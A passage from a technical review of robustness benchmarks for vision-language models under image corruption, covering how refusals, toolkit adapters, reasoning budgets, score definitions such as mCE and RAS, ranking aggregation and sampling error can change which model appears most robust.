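MiniGPT-v2's refusals to caption corrupted images lowered its MMCBench score, and OpenFlamingo's low score also has a cause other than poor vision. Zhang and colleagues note that the language model in one version of OpenFlamingo was not trained to follow instructions, so it sometimes ignored the request for a caption. On random images, OpenFlamingo scored 505 out of a possible 2,900 under light corruption and 477 under heavy corruption, while CogVLM, the best model, scored 886 and 841. If OpenFlamingo often ignored the task, neither its low scores nor its smaller loss (28 points against CogVLM's 45) shows how robust it is to corruption.

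Leaving refusals out of the score creates the opposite error. *PhoneQC* (2026), a benchmark for inspecting used smartphones, applied four corruptions to the same 80 cases and averaged scores over the cases each model answered. It warns that corruption can change whether a model answers, as well as the visible evidence. Suppose a model answers all 80 clean cases and gets 56 right, or 70%. Under blur, it answers only 40 and gets 30 right. Its accuracy on answered cases rises to 75%, while its accuracy on all cases falls to 37.5%. Both figures are useful only when reported with the refusal rate.

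### What shared toolkits standardize

VLMEvalKit and lmms-eval are open-source toolkits for running many VLMs on many benchmarks. Their shared code loads the questions, supplies a default prompt for each benchmark, extracts the answers and calculates the scores. Agarwal and colleagues released MVTamperBench through VLMEvalKit, which makes it easier to add models under the same scoring rules.

Each model still needs an adapter, the code that translates the toolkit's standard request into the model's own format. The adapter may set the maximum image size, the number of video frames and the length limit on replies, and it may replace the default prompt with one that suits the model. Two models in the same toolkit can therefore receive different images and prompts. A campaign should publish its adapter settings along with the toolkit version. It can also record the number of visual tokens for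 every answer, as *Not All Error Yields to Scale* does, to reveal many differences in resizing.

### Closed models and reasoning budgets

Models available only through an online interface are harder to control. Their preprocessing is often undocumented, and *Steal the Patch Size* (2026) had to infer it from the models' answers. Those answers could vary even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. A provider can also update a model without changing its name. If the clean run happens before an update and the blurred run after it, the drop in score combines the effects of the blur and the update. Evaluators can use dated model versions where providers offer them, mix clean and corrupted requests in one run, and repeat some clean questions at the end.

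Some hosted models can also run tools that crop, enlarge or rotate an image. Such a model might turn an upside-down photograph the right way up before answering. This helps users, but comparing the model with one that has no tools measures the effect of the tools as well as the network's robustness. Where the interface allows it, researchers should test with the tools on and off.

In a 2026 study, Vankadaru and DuTell tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, and found that blur and noise made all three less likely to answer from the image when it contradicted their expectations. This is some evidence that recent closed models are still sensitive to these corruptions. But the study measured whether the models followed the image or their expectations, so it does not show how much accuracy they would lose on ordinary questions.

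A model's reasoning budget, the amount of text it can write before its final answer, can also affect the result. Saxena and colleagues tested two sizes of Qwen3-VL, first answering directly and then reasoning step by step on request. They also tested separate "Thinking" versions trained to reason at length. The table gives clean accuracy in percent and the mean drop over all 133 settings in percentage points. The drops for direct answers are calculated from the paper's other scores.

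| Model and mode | MMBench, clean | MMBench, mean drop | MMMU-Pro, clean | MMMU-Pro, mean drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, direct | 88.4 | 1.9 | 31.5 | −0.5 |
| 4B, step by step | 86.9 | 2.5 | 32.1 | 1.3 |
| 4B, Thinking | 89.3 | 1.8 | 43.5 | 2.5 |
| 8B, direct | 90.2 | 2.5 | 35.2 | 0.5 |
| 8B, step by step | 89.6 | 3.2 | 42.0 | 3.1 |
| 8B, Thinking | 91.1 | 3.0 | 50.0 | 3.8 |

On MMMU-Pro, the Thinking versions lose more accuracy than the direct ones but still score much higher on the average corrupted image. The 8B Thinking version averages 46.2%, compared with 34.7% for the direct version. In each version's worst setting, however, the gap nearly disappears. The 8B Thinking version falls 23.1 points to 26.9%, and the direct version falls 9.0 points to 26.2%. Longer reasoning seems to help only when the image still contains enough information.

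This comparison does not isolate the effect of the reasoning budget, because the Thinking versions were also trained differently. They used random sampling and a limit of 8,192 tokens, while the other runs used deterministic decoding and a limit of 2,048. If damaged images lead to longer reasoning, more replies may reach the limit before giving an answer. Reporting the share of unfinished replies in each setting would show how much of the drop they account for.

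### Common or recommended settings

Benchmarks commonly give every model the same image size, prompt and decoding rules. This removes many alternative explanations for a difference in scores, but it can handicap some models. *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025) gives every model the 224-pixel centre crop suited to the lowest-resolution one. In a test of reading, that crop would remove much of a high-resolution model's advantage. Zhang and colleagues used greedy decoding (always choosing the most likely next token) wherever they could, and describe their results as a lower bound because other decoding methods might suit some models better.

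Each developer's recommended settings are closer to what users get, so they are the better basis for choosing a product. But the ranking then also depends on developers' choices about resolution, prompts and reasoning length, and on how carefully each developer documents good settings.

A general benchmark should base its main ranking on each model's recommended settings and check it by running all models with a common configuration on a subset of the questions. In both cases, each model's settings must stay the same for clean and corrupted images. If a model leads only with its recommended settings, its advantage may come from higher resolution or a longer reasoning budget. The benchmark should report those differences beside the ranking.

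## Turning answers into scores and one ranking

A campaign measures each model's accuracy on clean images, without images and in every corruption setting. To rank the models, its designers have to decide how to score a loss of accuracy and how to combine those scores across corruptions and tasks. Either decision can change which model ranks first.

### Seven scores for the same answers

Let $a_0$ be clean accuracy, $a$ accuracy on corrupted images, $a_\varnothing$ accuracy without images and $r$ the accuracy of random guessing. In this example, model A answers 90% of the questions correctly on clean images, 80% on corrupted ones and 40% without images. The figures for model B are 60%, 55% and 45%. Every question has four options, so $r$ is 25%. The last two scores need a reference model, which here is model B.

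| Score | Formula | Question it answers | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted accuracy | $a$ | How often is the model right on degraded images? | 80% | 55% |
| Accuracy drop | $a_0-a$ | How many points does it lose? | 10 | 5 |
| Retained share | $a/a_0$ | How much of its clean accuracy does it keep? | 88.9% | 91.7% |
| Chance-corrected retained share | $(a-r)/(a_0-r)$ | How much of its lead over guessing does it keep? | 84.6% | 85.7% |
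| Relative corruption error | $(a_0-a)/(a_0-a_\varnothing)$ | How much of the benefit of seeing the image does it lose? | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Mean corruption error (mCE) | error ÷ reference model's error | How many errors does it make for each error of the reference? | 44% | 100% |
| Relative mCE | drop ÷ reference model's drop | How much does it lose for each point the reference loses? | 200% | 100% |

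Model A does better on corrupted accuracy, relative corruption error and mCE, while Model B does better on the other four scores. For someone choosing a model for a camera, corrupted accuracy is enough reason to choose A. It is harder to tell which model has the more robust vision, because even the scores that adjust for A's higher starting accuracy rank the two differently.

The disagreement comes from the floor that each score assumes. The chance-corrected share, which *ChEF* uses, and the relative corruption error of Saxena and colleagues are both versions of one formula with a floor $f$:

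$$\frac{a-f}{a_0-f}=1-\frac{a_0-a}{a_0-f}.$$

The floor $f$ is 0 for the plain retained share, $r$ for the chance-corrected share, and $a_\varnothing$ for one minus the relative corruption error. If both models have the same floor, A scores higher than B when $f$ exceeds 30%. If the questions had three options instead of four, chance would be 33.3%, and A would win on the chance-corrected share with the same accuracies. With the no-image baseline as the floor, B's clean accuracy is only 15 points above its floor and corruption removes a third of that margin, whereas A's is 50 points above its floor and corruption removes a fifth.

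The no-image baseline is the most informative floor for a study of vision because it excludes answers that a model can reach from the text, but it is also the hardest floor to measure well.

### Small denominators

On the MMMU-Pro questions in VLM-RobustBench, Qwen3-VL-4B ranks first of nine models on relative corruption error but sixth on mCE. The table lists five of the nine models. The mean drop and mean corrupted accuracy are calculated from the published scores.

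| Model | Clean accuracy | Visual gain | Mean drop | Mean relative corruption error | Mean corrupted accuracy | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 31.5 | 7.1 | −0.5 | −6.8% | 32.0 | 98.9% |
| Molmo2-8B | 31.2 | 7.4 | 0.1 | 1.0% | 31.1 | 100.0% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 42.0 | 15.1 | 0.8 | 5.2% | 41.2 | 85.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 40.7 | 17.0 | 2.1 | 12.1% | 38.6 | 89.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.0 | 10.8 | 2.6 | 24.2% | 30.4 | 101.1% |

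Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy rose by half a point on average across the corrupted settings, which is fewer than three of the 532 questions. Dividing this by its visual gain of 7.1 points gives a score of −6.8%. On MMBench, where its visual gain is 48.2 points, the same half point would give −1.0%. The visual gain is also uncertain. If the model had guessed ten more questions correctly without images, its visual gain would be 5.2 points and its score about −9%.

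Saxena and colleagues point out that every visual gain in their data exceeds 7 points, so the division is well defined, but the ratio can still be unstable. They reasonably read the negative score as confirmation that the model hardly uses the images in these questions. That doesn't justify calling the model the most robust of the nine. On the average corrupted setting, InternVL3.5-14B answers 41% of the questions correctly, against 32% for Qwen3-VL-4B.

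They also state in their summary that the InternVL3.5 models, with moderate clean accuracy and high visual gain, do better on relative corruption error than on mCE. Their MMBench results contradict this, since the three InternVL models have three of the four worst relative corruption errors and rank sixth to eighth on mCE.

The chance-corrected share fails in a similar way when a model scores near chance on clean images. In *ChEF*'s main results, the early VLM Kosmos-2 scored 34.6% on ScienceQA, where random choice gives 35.8%. Its denominator would be −1.2 points, so losing accuracy would raise its score. A campaign can avoid such results by setting a minimum denominator in advance and reporting only raw accuracies for models below it.

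### The reference model in mCE

When Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced mCE with ImageNet-C, they divided by the errors of AlexNet so that hard corruptions would not dominate the average. With $E_{k,s}$ for a model's error rate under corruption $k$ at severity $s$, and $K$ corruptions in all,

$$\mathrm{CE}_k=\frac{\sum_s E_{k,s}}{\sum_s E^{\text{ref}}_{k,s}},\qquad \mathrm{mCE}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{CE}_k .$$

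Relative mCE replaces each error rate with its increase over the clean error rate:

$$\text{relative CE}_k=\frac{\sum_s \left(E_{k,s}-E_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_s \left(E^{\text{ref}}_{k,s}-E^{\text{ref}}_{\text{clean}}\right)} .$$

mCE is a weighted sum of a model's errors, where each corruption's weight is one divided by the reference model's error on it. Corruptions on which the reference model has a low error therefore count for more. For example, suppose that on two corruptions, model C has errors of 10% and 40%, and another model, D, has errors of 20% and 28%.

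| Model | Errors | mCE with reference errors (20, 80) | mCE with reference errors (80, 40) | Plain mean error | Geometric mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 10, 40 | 50.0% | 56.3% | 25.0 | 20.0 |
| D | 20, 28 | 67.5% | 47.5% | 24.0 | 23.7 |

Model C wins with one reference and D with the other, although neither model has changed.

A geometric mean removes this dependence. The geometric mean of the ratios equals the geometric mean of the model's errors divided by that of the reference's errors,

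$$\Big(\prod_k \frac{E_k}{E_k^{\text{ref}}}\Big)^{1/K}=\frac{\big(\prod_k E_k\big)^{1/K}}{\big(\prod_k E_k^{\text{ref}}\big)^{1/K}},$$

and the denominator is the same for every model, so it cannot affect the order. Model C then wins with any reference. But this result also reflects a judgment about weights. A geometric mean gives as much credit for cutting an error from 2% to 1% as for cutting one from 40% to 20%, and it falls to zero if a model makes no errors on a single corruption. On the plain mean error, D is slightly better.

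Saxena and colleagues use the tested model with the lowest clean accuracy as their reference, which is Gemma 3 on MMBench and Molmo2-8B on MMMU-Pro. Adding a weaker model would therefore change the reference and could reorder the existing models, which a fixed reference would prevent. Relative mCE would be unusable on MMMU-Pro with Molmo2-8B as the reference, because that model loses less than a tenth of a point on average, which would leave many denominators close to zero or negative.

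A model with high clean accuracy tends to have a good mCE. Across the nine models on MMBench, the rank correlation between the two is about 0.85. The main exception is InternVL3.5-8B, which is third on clean accuracy and sixth on mCE. Isolating the effect of corruption therefore also requires a measure of how much accuracy each model loses relative to its clean score.

### Yes-or-no answers

Detection tasks need their own scores. Agarwal and colleagues rank the models in MVTamperBench by F1, averaged over the five kinds of tampering. A model that always answers "yes" scores 0.667 on their balanced data, as shown earlier, and a more discerning model can score lower. For example, a model that flags 40% of the tampered clips and no untampered ones has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.4 and an F1 of 0.571. It is right on 70% of the clips, compared with 50% for the model that always answers "yes".

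The reason is that F1 ignores correct "no" answers. Let $H$ be the share of tampered clips that a model flags and $F$ the share of untampered clips that it flags. With equal numbers of each,

$$F_1=\frac{2H}{1+H+F},\qquad \text{balanced accuracy}=\frac{H+(1-F)}{2}.$$

Balanced accuracy gives the two classes equal weight even when one is larger, and always answering "yes" or always answering "no" scores exactly 50%.

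Another measure is $d'=z(H)-z(F)$, where $z$ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. It comes from signal-detection theory, which psychologists developed to separate what people can perceive from how readily they say "yes". A $d'$ of 0 means that the model flags both classes equally often.

| Model | Tampered clips flagged | Untampered clips flagged | F1 | Balanced accuracy | $d'$ |
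|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 95% | 80% | 0.69 | 57.5% | 0.8 |
| Cautious | 50% | 5% | 0.65 | 72.5% | 1.6 |

F1 ranks the eager model first, while the other two measures rank the cautious one well ahead. The $d'$ measure assumes that the model's evidence follows normal curves of equal width for both classes, and one pair of rates is not enough to check this. It also needs a small adjustment when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, such as adding half a clip to each count. Balanced accuracy is easier to explain and is probably the better default.

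The tie between Aria and InternVL2.5-8B in MVTamperBench is ambiguous in the same way. On balanced data, a model with their F1 of 0.72 could flag every tampered clip and 77% of the untampered ones, for an accuracy of 61%, or flag 56% of the tampered clips with no false alarms, for an accuracy of 78%. Only the shares of tampered and untampered clips that each model flags would show whether the two perform alike. The highest scores in the table are less ambiguous, since an F1 above 0.8 on balanced data requires an accuracy of at least 75%.

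Answer bias is common enough to matter. *ChEF* tested whether models report objects that are absent from a picture, and models that tended to answer "yes" had recall close to 100% but accuracy of only about 50%.

### Worst cases and consistency

A mean over all 133 settings in VLM-RobustBench can look reassuring while a few settings ruin the model. Saxena and colleagues therefore add several measures of the tail. *Worst-case drop* is the largest drop in any setting. *Severe-failure rate* is the share of settings in which a model loses more than a tenth of its clean accuracy:

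$$\text{severe-failure rate}=\frac{1}{133}\sum_{k,s}\mathbf 1\big[\Delta_{k,s}>0.1\,a_0\big].$$

They also report the worst drop at low severity and the share of low-severity corruptions that lower the score by at most one point. The table shows four models' results on MMBench, with the mean drop calculated from other published scores.

| Model | Mean drop | Worst-case drop | Severe-failure rate | Worst drop at low severity | Low-severity corruptions costing at most 1 point |
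|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 1.9 | 26.3 | 3.8% | 7.0 | 88.1% |
| Molmo2-8B | 2.1 | 33.9 | 4.5% | 6.3 | 90.5% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 2.7 | 29.4 | 9.0% | 9.5 | 88.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.8 | 32.1 | 8.3% | 10.7 | 69.0% |

Molmo2-8B has the largest worst-case drop of all nine models and the largest share of nearly harmless low-severity corruptions. InternVL3.5-14B has a smaller worst-case drop but fails severely in 12 settings, compared with 6 for Molmo2-8B. Which model is safer depends on whether the images it receives will ever look like the single worst setting.

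The worst-case drop depends on a single setting, so adding one extreme corruption can change it for every model. Chance errors also inflate it, because it is the largest of many measured drops. The mean drop over the worst tenth of settings, 13 of the 133, would be steadier.

The severe-failure rate has a different weakness, which is that its threshold changes with clean accuracy. A model has to lose about 9 points on MMBench to count as failing severely, but only 3 to 4 points on MMMU-Pro. Gemma's higher rate on MMMU-Pro (27.1%, compared with 8.3% on MMBench) therefore doesn't mean that its failures there are more serious.

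These measures count bad settings. A user may care more about whether the model gets the same question right every time. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, scored this kind of consistency on 544 simple prompts. The prompts form 136 families, each with one seed prompt and three close variants. The researchers sampled six answers per prompt. If $c$ of the six are correct, the chance that four answers drawn from them are all correct is

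$$\mathrm{pass}^4=\binom{c}{4}\Big/\binom{6}{4},$$

and the score for a family is the product over its four prompts. A model that gets five of six answers right on every prompt has an ordinary accuracy of 83%. Its chance of four correct answers is 1/3 for each prompt and 1/81, or about 1%, for the family.

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The five best answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try but averaged 85.8% on the family score. While building the benchmark, the researchers kept only prompts that at least one model failed, so the gap is probably wider than it would be on ordinary simple questions. They varied wording and layout but did not test corruptions as such.

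However, the idea carries over directly. A campaign can report the share of questions that a model answers correctly on the clean image and in every setting on a stated list. Suppose a model is 90% accurate in each of ten settings. Its average accuracy is 90%, but the share of questions it answers correctly in all ten settings depends on how its errors are distributed. That share is 90% if the model always fails on the same questions, about 35% if the errors fall independently, and zero if it fails on each question in exactly one setting.

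The list of corruptions must be short and realistic, because a model will get almost any question wrong under at least one of 133 settings. A few low-severity corruptions that occur in the intended use would be a sensible choice.

### Confidence as well as correctness

A corruption can weaken a model's support for an answer without changing the answer. Sui and colleagues designed the Robustness Alignment Score (RAS) for Bench-C to detect this. They convert the model's internal scores for the answer options into probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_K$ that add up to 1, and calculate two quantities for the clean image and again for the corrupted one:

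$$u=\frac{-\sum_k p_k\log p_k}{\log K},\qquad m=\big|\mathbf 1[\text{answer correct}]-\max_k p_k\big|.$$

The uncertainty $u$ runs from 0, when all the probability is on one option, to 1, when the options are equally likely. The mismatch $m$ is small when the model is confident and right, or unsure and wrong. With $\Delta u$ and $\Delta m$ for the changes from clean to corrupted, and $[x]_+$ for the larger of $x$ and 0,

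$$\mathrm{RAS}=-\Delta m-[\Delta m]_+[-\Delta u]_+-[\Delta u]_+[-\Delta m]_+ .$$

The first term rewards a better match between confidence and correctness. The second adds a penalty when the match is worse and certainty is higher, and the third reduces the reward when the match is better but certainty is lower. RAS lies between −2 and 1.

For example, a model answering a four-option question about a clean image might give the correct option, A, a probability of 0.7 and each of the others 0.1.

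| Corrupted image | $\Delta m$ | $\Delta u$ | RAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| A falls to 0.4, the others rise to 0.2 each; still right | +0.30 | +0.28 | −0.30 |
| D rises to 0.7, the others are at 0.1 each; wrong | +0.40 | 0 | −0.40 |
| D rises to 0.9, the others share the rest equally; wrong | +0.60 | −0.36 | −0.82 |

Accuracy does not change at all in the first row, although the support for the right answer has nearly halved.

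Sui and colleagues conclude from 13 models that answer-level robustness does not match this deeper kind of robustness. The table lists five of the models, with corrupted accuracy calculated from the other columns.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Drop | Retained share | Corrupted accuracy | RAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emu3 | 35.2 | 4.1 | 88.4% | 31.1 | −0.057 |
| Falcon2 | 44.1 | 4.0 | 90.9% | 40.1 | −0.058 |
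| mPLUG-Owl3 | 46.5 | 4.9 | 89.4% | 41.6 | −0.049 |
| SAIL-VL | 58.0 | 6.3 | 89.2% | 51.7 | −0.073 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 66.7 | 11.5 | 82.8% | 55.2 | −0.118 |

Falcon2 has the smallest drop and mPLUG-Owl3 has the best RAS, but the two measures rank all 13 models almost identically, with a rank correlation of about 0.97. They agree because the answers that changed account for about four-fifths of the overall RAS. Answers that changed from right to wrong have an average RAS of −0.71 and those that changed from wrong to right average +0.46, while answers that stayed right or stayed wrong average about −0.02.

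So RAS adds little to a ranking of models, at least on this data. It is more useful for finding individual answers that a slightly stronger corruption would probably change. Sui and colleagues also caution that the option probabilities are not calibrated or comparable between model families, which is another reason not to rank models by them. Providers of closed models often withhold these probabilities, so evaluators would have to estimate them by sampling many answers.

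The reversal between models A and B also occurs among real models in the table. Emu3 ranks above SAIL-VL on drop but below it on retained share. Qwen2.5-VL is the worst of all 13 models on drop, retained share and RAS, but the best on corrupted accuracy. If all the questions had four options, Emu3 would keep 60% of its lead over guessing and Qwen2.5-VL would keep 72%, so Qwen2.5-VL would rank above Emu3, the opposite of their order on plain retained share.

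### Averaging across corruptions and tasks

The scores for each corruption and task are usually combined into a weighted mean. Equal weights are a choice too, as the earlier comparison of weights per corruption and per category showed. A mean also assumes that a point is worth the same for every corruption and task. According to *Vote'n'Rank* (2022), a study of how to combine benchmark tasks, many benchmarks don't meet this condition.

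According to *Robust-U1*, R-Bench scores multiple-choice questions by accuracy, while GPT-3.5-turbo grades open answers and captions against reference texts. An overall score then mixes shares of correct answers with a language model's grades. Suppose multiple-choice accuracy ranges from 0.50 to 0.80 across the models, while caption grades range only from 0.50 to 0.60. Model X scores 0.80 on multiple choice and 0.50 on captions, and model Y scores 0.70 and 0.58. X wins on the plain mean, 0.65 to 0.64. If each task's scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, Y wins, 0.73 to 0.50. The multiple-choice task has three times the influence on the plain mean because its scores cover a range three times as wide.

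Stretched scores depend on the best and worst models in the comparison, so adding one very weak captioning model could restore X's lead.

Another approach discards the size of the differences and keeps only the order. *Mean win rate* is the share of comparisons that a model wins against the other models, over all tasks:

$$\bar w_i=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\big[\text{model } i \text{ beats model } j \text{ on task } k\big],$$

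for $m$ models and $n$ tasks. HELM, a broad benchmark of language models that *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) introduced, used this score. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) describes it as a Borda count over HELM's 16 main scenarios. In a Borda count, an old voting method, the top model on each task gets $m-1$ points, the next gets $m-2$, and so on down to zero. Without ties, the two methods give the same order, as Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) note in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*

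Ranks solve the problem of mixed scales, but they treat a lead of 0.1 points like a lead of 10. This is a serious drawback in corruption tests because many settings barely affect any model, and the models' order in those settings may be mostly chance.

### Rankings that change when a model or task is added

With mean win rate, the order of two models can depend on a third. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) gives an example with nine tasks, which could just as well be nine corruptions. Models P, Q and R are already on the leaderboard when someone adds model S.

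| Number of tasks | Order before | Order after |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | P, Q, R | P, Q, S, R |
| 3 | Q, R, P | Q, S, R, P |
| 2 | R, P, Q | R, P, Q, S |

Before the addition, P and Q win ten comparisons each and R wins seven. Afterwards Q has 19 wins, P has 16, S has 10 and R has 9. Q now leads P, although neither has a new answer on any task. Q gains more because it beats S on all nine tasks and P beats it on only six. (The paper prints 17 wins for P, but the orders give 16, and the conclusion is the same.)

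This is an instance of Arrow's theorem, a result about elections from 1950 that Zhang and Hardt apply to benchmarks by treating tasks as voters and models as candidates. With three or more models and tasks, no method that uses only the order on each task can meet all of these conditions:

- it works for every possible set of task rankings
- no single task decides the result alone
- a model that wins on every task also wins overall
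- the order of two models depends only on how those two compare on each task

Mean win rate violates the last condition. The theorem covers every possible set of rankings, but real results may be more orderly. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) describes a "single-peaked" structure in HELM's results on MMLU, a large set of exam questions. Rankings have this structure if the models can be placed on a line where each task has a best point and models rank lower on that task the further they are from it. Ordering each pair of models by which one does better on more tasks then gives a consistent ranking. Nobody seems to have checked whether results on corrupted images have this structure.

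A mean of accuracies does not depend on which other models are present, but it is unstable in another way. Zhang and Hardt replaced some correct labels in a task with random ones. This leaves the expected order of the models on that task unchanged but shrinks the gaps between them, so the task counts for less in the mean. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, such changes reordered the top models. Similarly, raising the severity of a corruption in a benchmark may widen the gaps between models without changing their order, and so give that corruption more influence.

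Across 18 benchmarks, the more the tasks disagreed about the models, the more such irrelevant changes could alter the ranking. None of the benchmarks combined varied tasks with a stable ranking better than a straight line drawn between two extremes, tasks that all give the same order and tasks that give random orders. A list of corruptions with little overlap therefore covers more kinds of weakness, but its overall ranking is likely to be less stable because the corruptions disagree more about the models.

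*The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) showed on several widely used benchmarks that the choice of tasks can substantially change which method looks best. A simple check for a corruption campaign is to leave out one corruption at a time, then one model at a time, and count how often the leader changes.

Mean win rate is harder to game than the plain mean. Gordienko and colleagues calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train on to rank a given model first. On 24 difficult language tasks with 4,507 models, the median was 22 tasks under mean win rate and 13 under the plain mean. A very large gain on one task can offset many small deficits under the plain mean, but under mean win rate a win on one task counts only once against each opponent, whatever its margin. A developer could game a corruption benchmark in a similar way by training on a few of its published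 corruptions.

### One number or a profile

Ranking models by their weakest task instead of their average can change which models rank highest. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that evaluation scores lose their value as evidence over time, compared the two methods on HELM Lite, with 54 models and ten tasks. The rankings were similar overall, with a correlation of 0.89, but their top fives had no models in common. On a smaller set of 22 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked fifth by average but twelfth by weakest task, because of one low score in mathematics.

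A weakest-link score, which rates each model by its weakest corruption setting, is appealing for safety, but models often share the same weakest setting. On MMBench, that setting would be strong upsampling for all four model families in VLM-RobustBench, so the ranking would be close to one based on upsampling alone.

Publishing a single score lets people rank the models they have to choose from and plot a trend over time as one line. It also limits selective reporting, provided that the campaign's organizers define the score before they see the results. With seven scores to choose from, most developers could find one on which their model looks good.

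A profile is useful because two models can have the same average but suit different users. In Zhang and colleagues' captioning results, Qwen-VL-Chat and one version of LLaVA both average 754 out of a possible 2,900.

| Model | Hard images, heavy corruption | Hard images, light corruption | Random images, heavy corruption | Random images, light corruption | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 631 | 803 | 738 | 844 | 754 |
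| LLaVA (LLaMA2 7B) | 687 | 786 | 747 | 796 | 754 |

On both sets of images, Qwen-VL-Chat is better under light corruption and LLaVA is better under heavy corruption. The tie in the last column would be a poor guide for someone choosing a model for either condition. Reporting scores at even a few levels of corruption helps. *Robust-R1* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for training VLMs to reason about image damage, and reports R-Bench results separately for low, medium and high intensity.

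HELM argues that no way of combining scores can suit every user, and it reports a matrix of tasks and measures for each model. Its leaderboard still used mean win rate, and a later version, HELM Capabilities, switched to the mean score in 2025. Most campaigns will likewise need both a summary score and the full table of results.

Corrupted accuracy, averaged with weights fixed in advance, is the best main score for most purposes. It has no denominator that can approach zero, needs no reference model and does not change when another model is added. Clean accuracy, the no-image baseline and the drop in each category should be reported with it, because a model can lead on corrupted accuracy just by being better on clean images. Publishing the accuracy for every setting as well lets readers calculate any of the seven scores.

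A claim that one model is more robust than another is strongest when every reasonable score gives the same order. On MMBench, Qwen3-VL-30B beats Gemma 3 on clean accuracy, mCE, relative corruption error, worst-case drop and severe-failure rate, so the choice of score hardly matters. The choice does matter when comparing Qwen3-VL-30B with Qwen3-VL-4B, because the larger model has better mCE and relative corruption error, but the smaller one has a smaller worst-case drop, and their severe-failure rates are equal.

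## Sampling error, sample size and cost

Saxena and colleagues drew 869 of the 4,329 questions in MMBench and 532 of the 2,658 in MMMU-Pro for VLM-RobustBench. A different draw would have given somewhat different scores, even though fixed seeds give every model the same noise and blur.

How much sampling error matters depends on what a score is meant to describe. *New Report* (US National Institute of Standards and Technology, February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on the questions in the set, from generalized accuracy, its performance on the wider range of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. With fixed seeds and deterministic decoding, benchmark accuracy has no sampling error. But a claim that VLMs are fragile under blur is about generalized accuracy, so sampling error still matters.

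### The error of a score and of a drop

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the basic formulas. For a score $p$ on $n$ independently drawn questions, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance deviation, is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The standard error is 1.1 points for a score of 88% on 869 questions and 2.1 points for a score of 35% on the 532 questions of MMMU-Pro. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so the two scores are 88% ± 2.2 and 35% ± 4.1. The standard error on MMMU-Pro may be larger, because the published scores move in steps of about 0.31 points, which fits 324 scored questions better than 532. With 324 questions, the standard error would be 2.6 points.

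A drop has a smaller error than these figures suggest, because the model answers the same questions twice and most of its answers stay right or stay wrong. If a share $b$ of the answers changes from right to wrong and a share $c$ from wrong to right, the drop is $b-c$ and its standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{drop}}=\sqrt{\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

If 6% of the answers change and the net drop is small, the sampling error in the drop is about 0.8 points on 869 questions. Treating the clean and corrupted scores as if they came from two unrelated sets of questions would double this estimate to 1.6 points. The table applies the formula to the average rates that Saxena and colleagues publish.

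| Question set and severity | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Standard error of the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench, low | 1.8% | 1.1% | 0.6 |
| MMBench, mid | 3.4% | 1.5% | 0.7 |
| MMBench, high | 6.3% | 1.8% | 1.0 |
| MMMU-Pro, low | 2.2% | 1.7% | 0.9 |
| MMMU-Pro, mid | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.0 |
| MMMU-Pro, high | 4.5% | 2.8% | 1.2 |

These errors are about as large as the one-point drop that Saxena and colleagues set as the limit for a "benign" corruption. With an error of 0.8 points, a corruption that has no effect would exceed this limit about 11% of the time, and one that actually lowers the score by two points would be labelled benign equally often.

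Miller also gives a formula for the number of questions needed. To detect a true difference $\delta$ 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm,

$$n=(1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{v}{\delta^2},$$

where $v$ is the variance of the per-question differences. With 6% of answers changing, $v$ is about 0.06, so a three-point drop needs about 520 questions and a one-point drop about 4,700, more than MMBench contains. Two different models usually disagree on more questions than one model does with itself. In Miller's example of such a comparison, detecting three points takes 969 questions, and he suggests at least 1,000 for new evaluations.

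Comparing the drops of two models is harder still, because both drops have sampling error. Under strong upsampling, Qwen3-VL-8B lost 30.2 points on MMBench and Qwen3-VL-4B lost 26.3. If the two models' errors were unrelated, the gap of 3.9 points would have a standard error of about 2.4, too large to rule out chance. The actual standard error is probably smaller, since related models tend to fail on the same questions. Calculating it requires each model's answer to each question, which is a good reason for campaigns to publish them.

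Deterministic decoding removes the randomness in a model's answers but doesn't necessarily reduce the total variance. Miller considers true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance of one sampled answer is 1/4, of which 1/12 comes from the choice of questions and 1/6 from the randomness of the answer. At temperature 0, every chance is rounded to 0 or 1, and the choice of questions alone produces a variance of 1/4. Averaging many sampled answers per question, or scoring the probability that the model gives the correct option, can bring the variance close to 1/12. The second method takes little compute for open models that answer with a single letter, although the resulting score is an average probability rather than plain accuracy.

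### When severity levels fall out of order

Sampling error also explains many of the monotonicity violations in VLM-RobustBench, where a stronger level of a corruption does less measured harm than a weaker one. If a corruption's three levels do equal harm, their measured drops can fall in six orders, only one of which rises from low to high, so chance alone produces a violation five times in six. Ties lower this rate slightly, as does any tendency of neighbouring levels to change the same answers.

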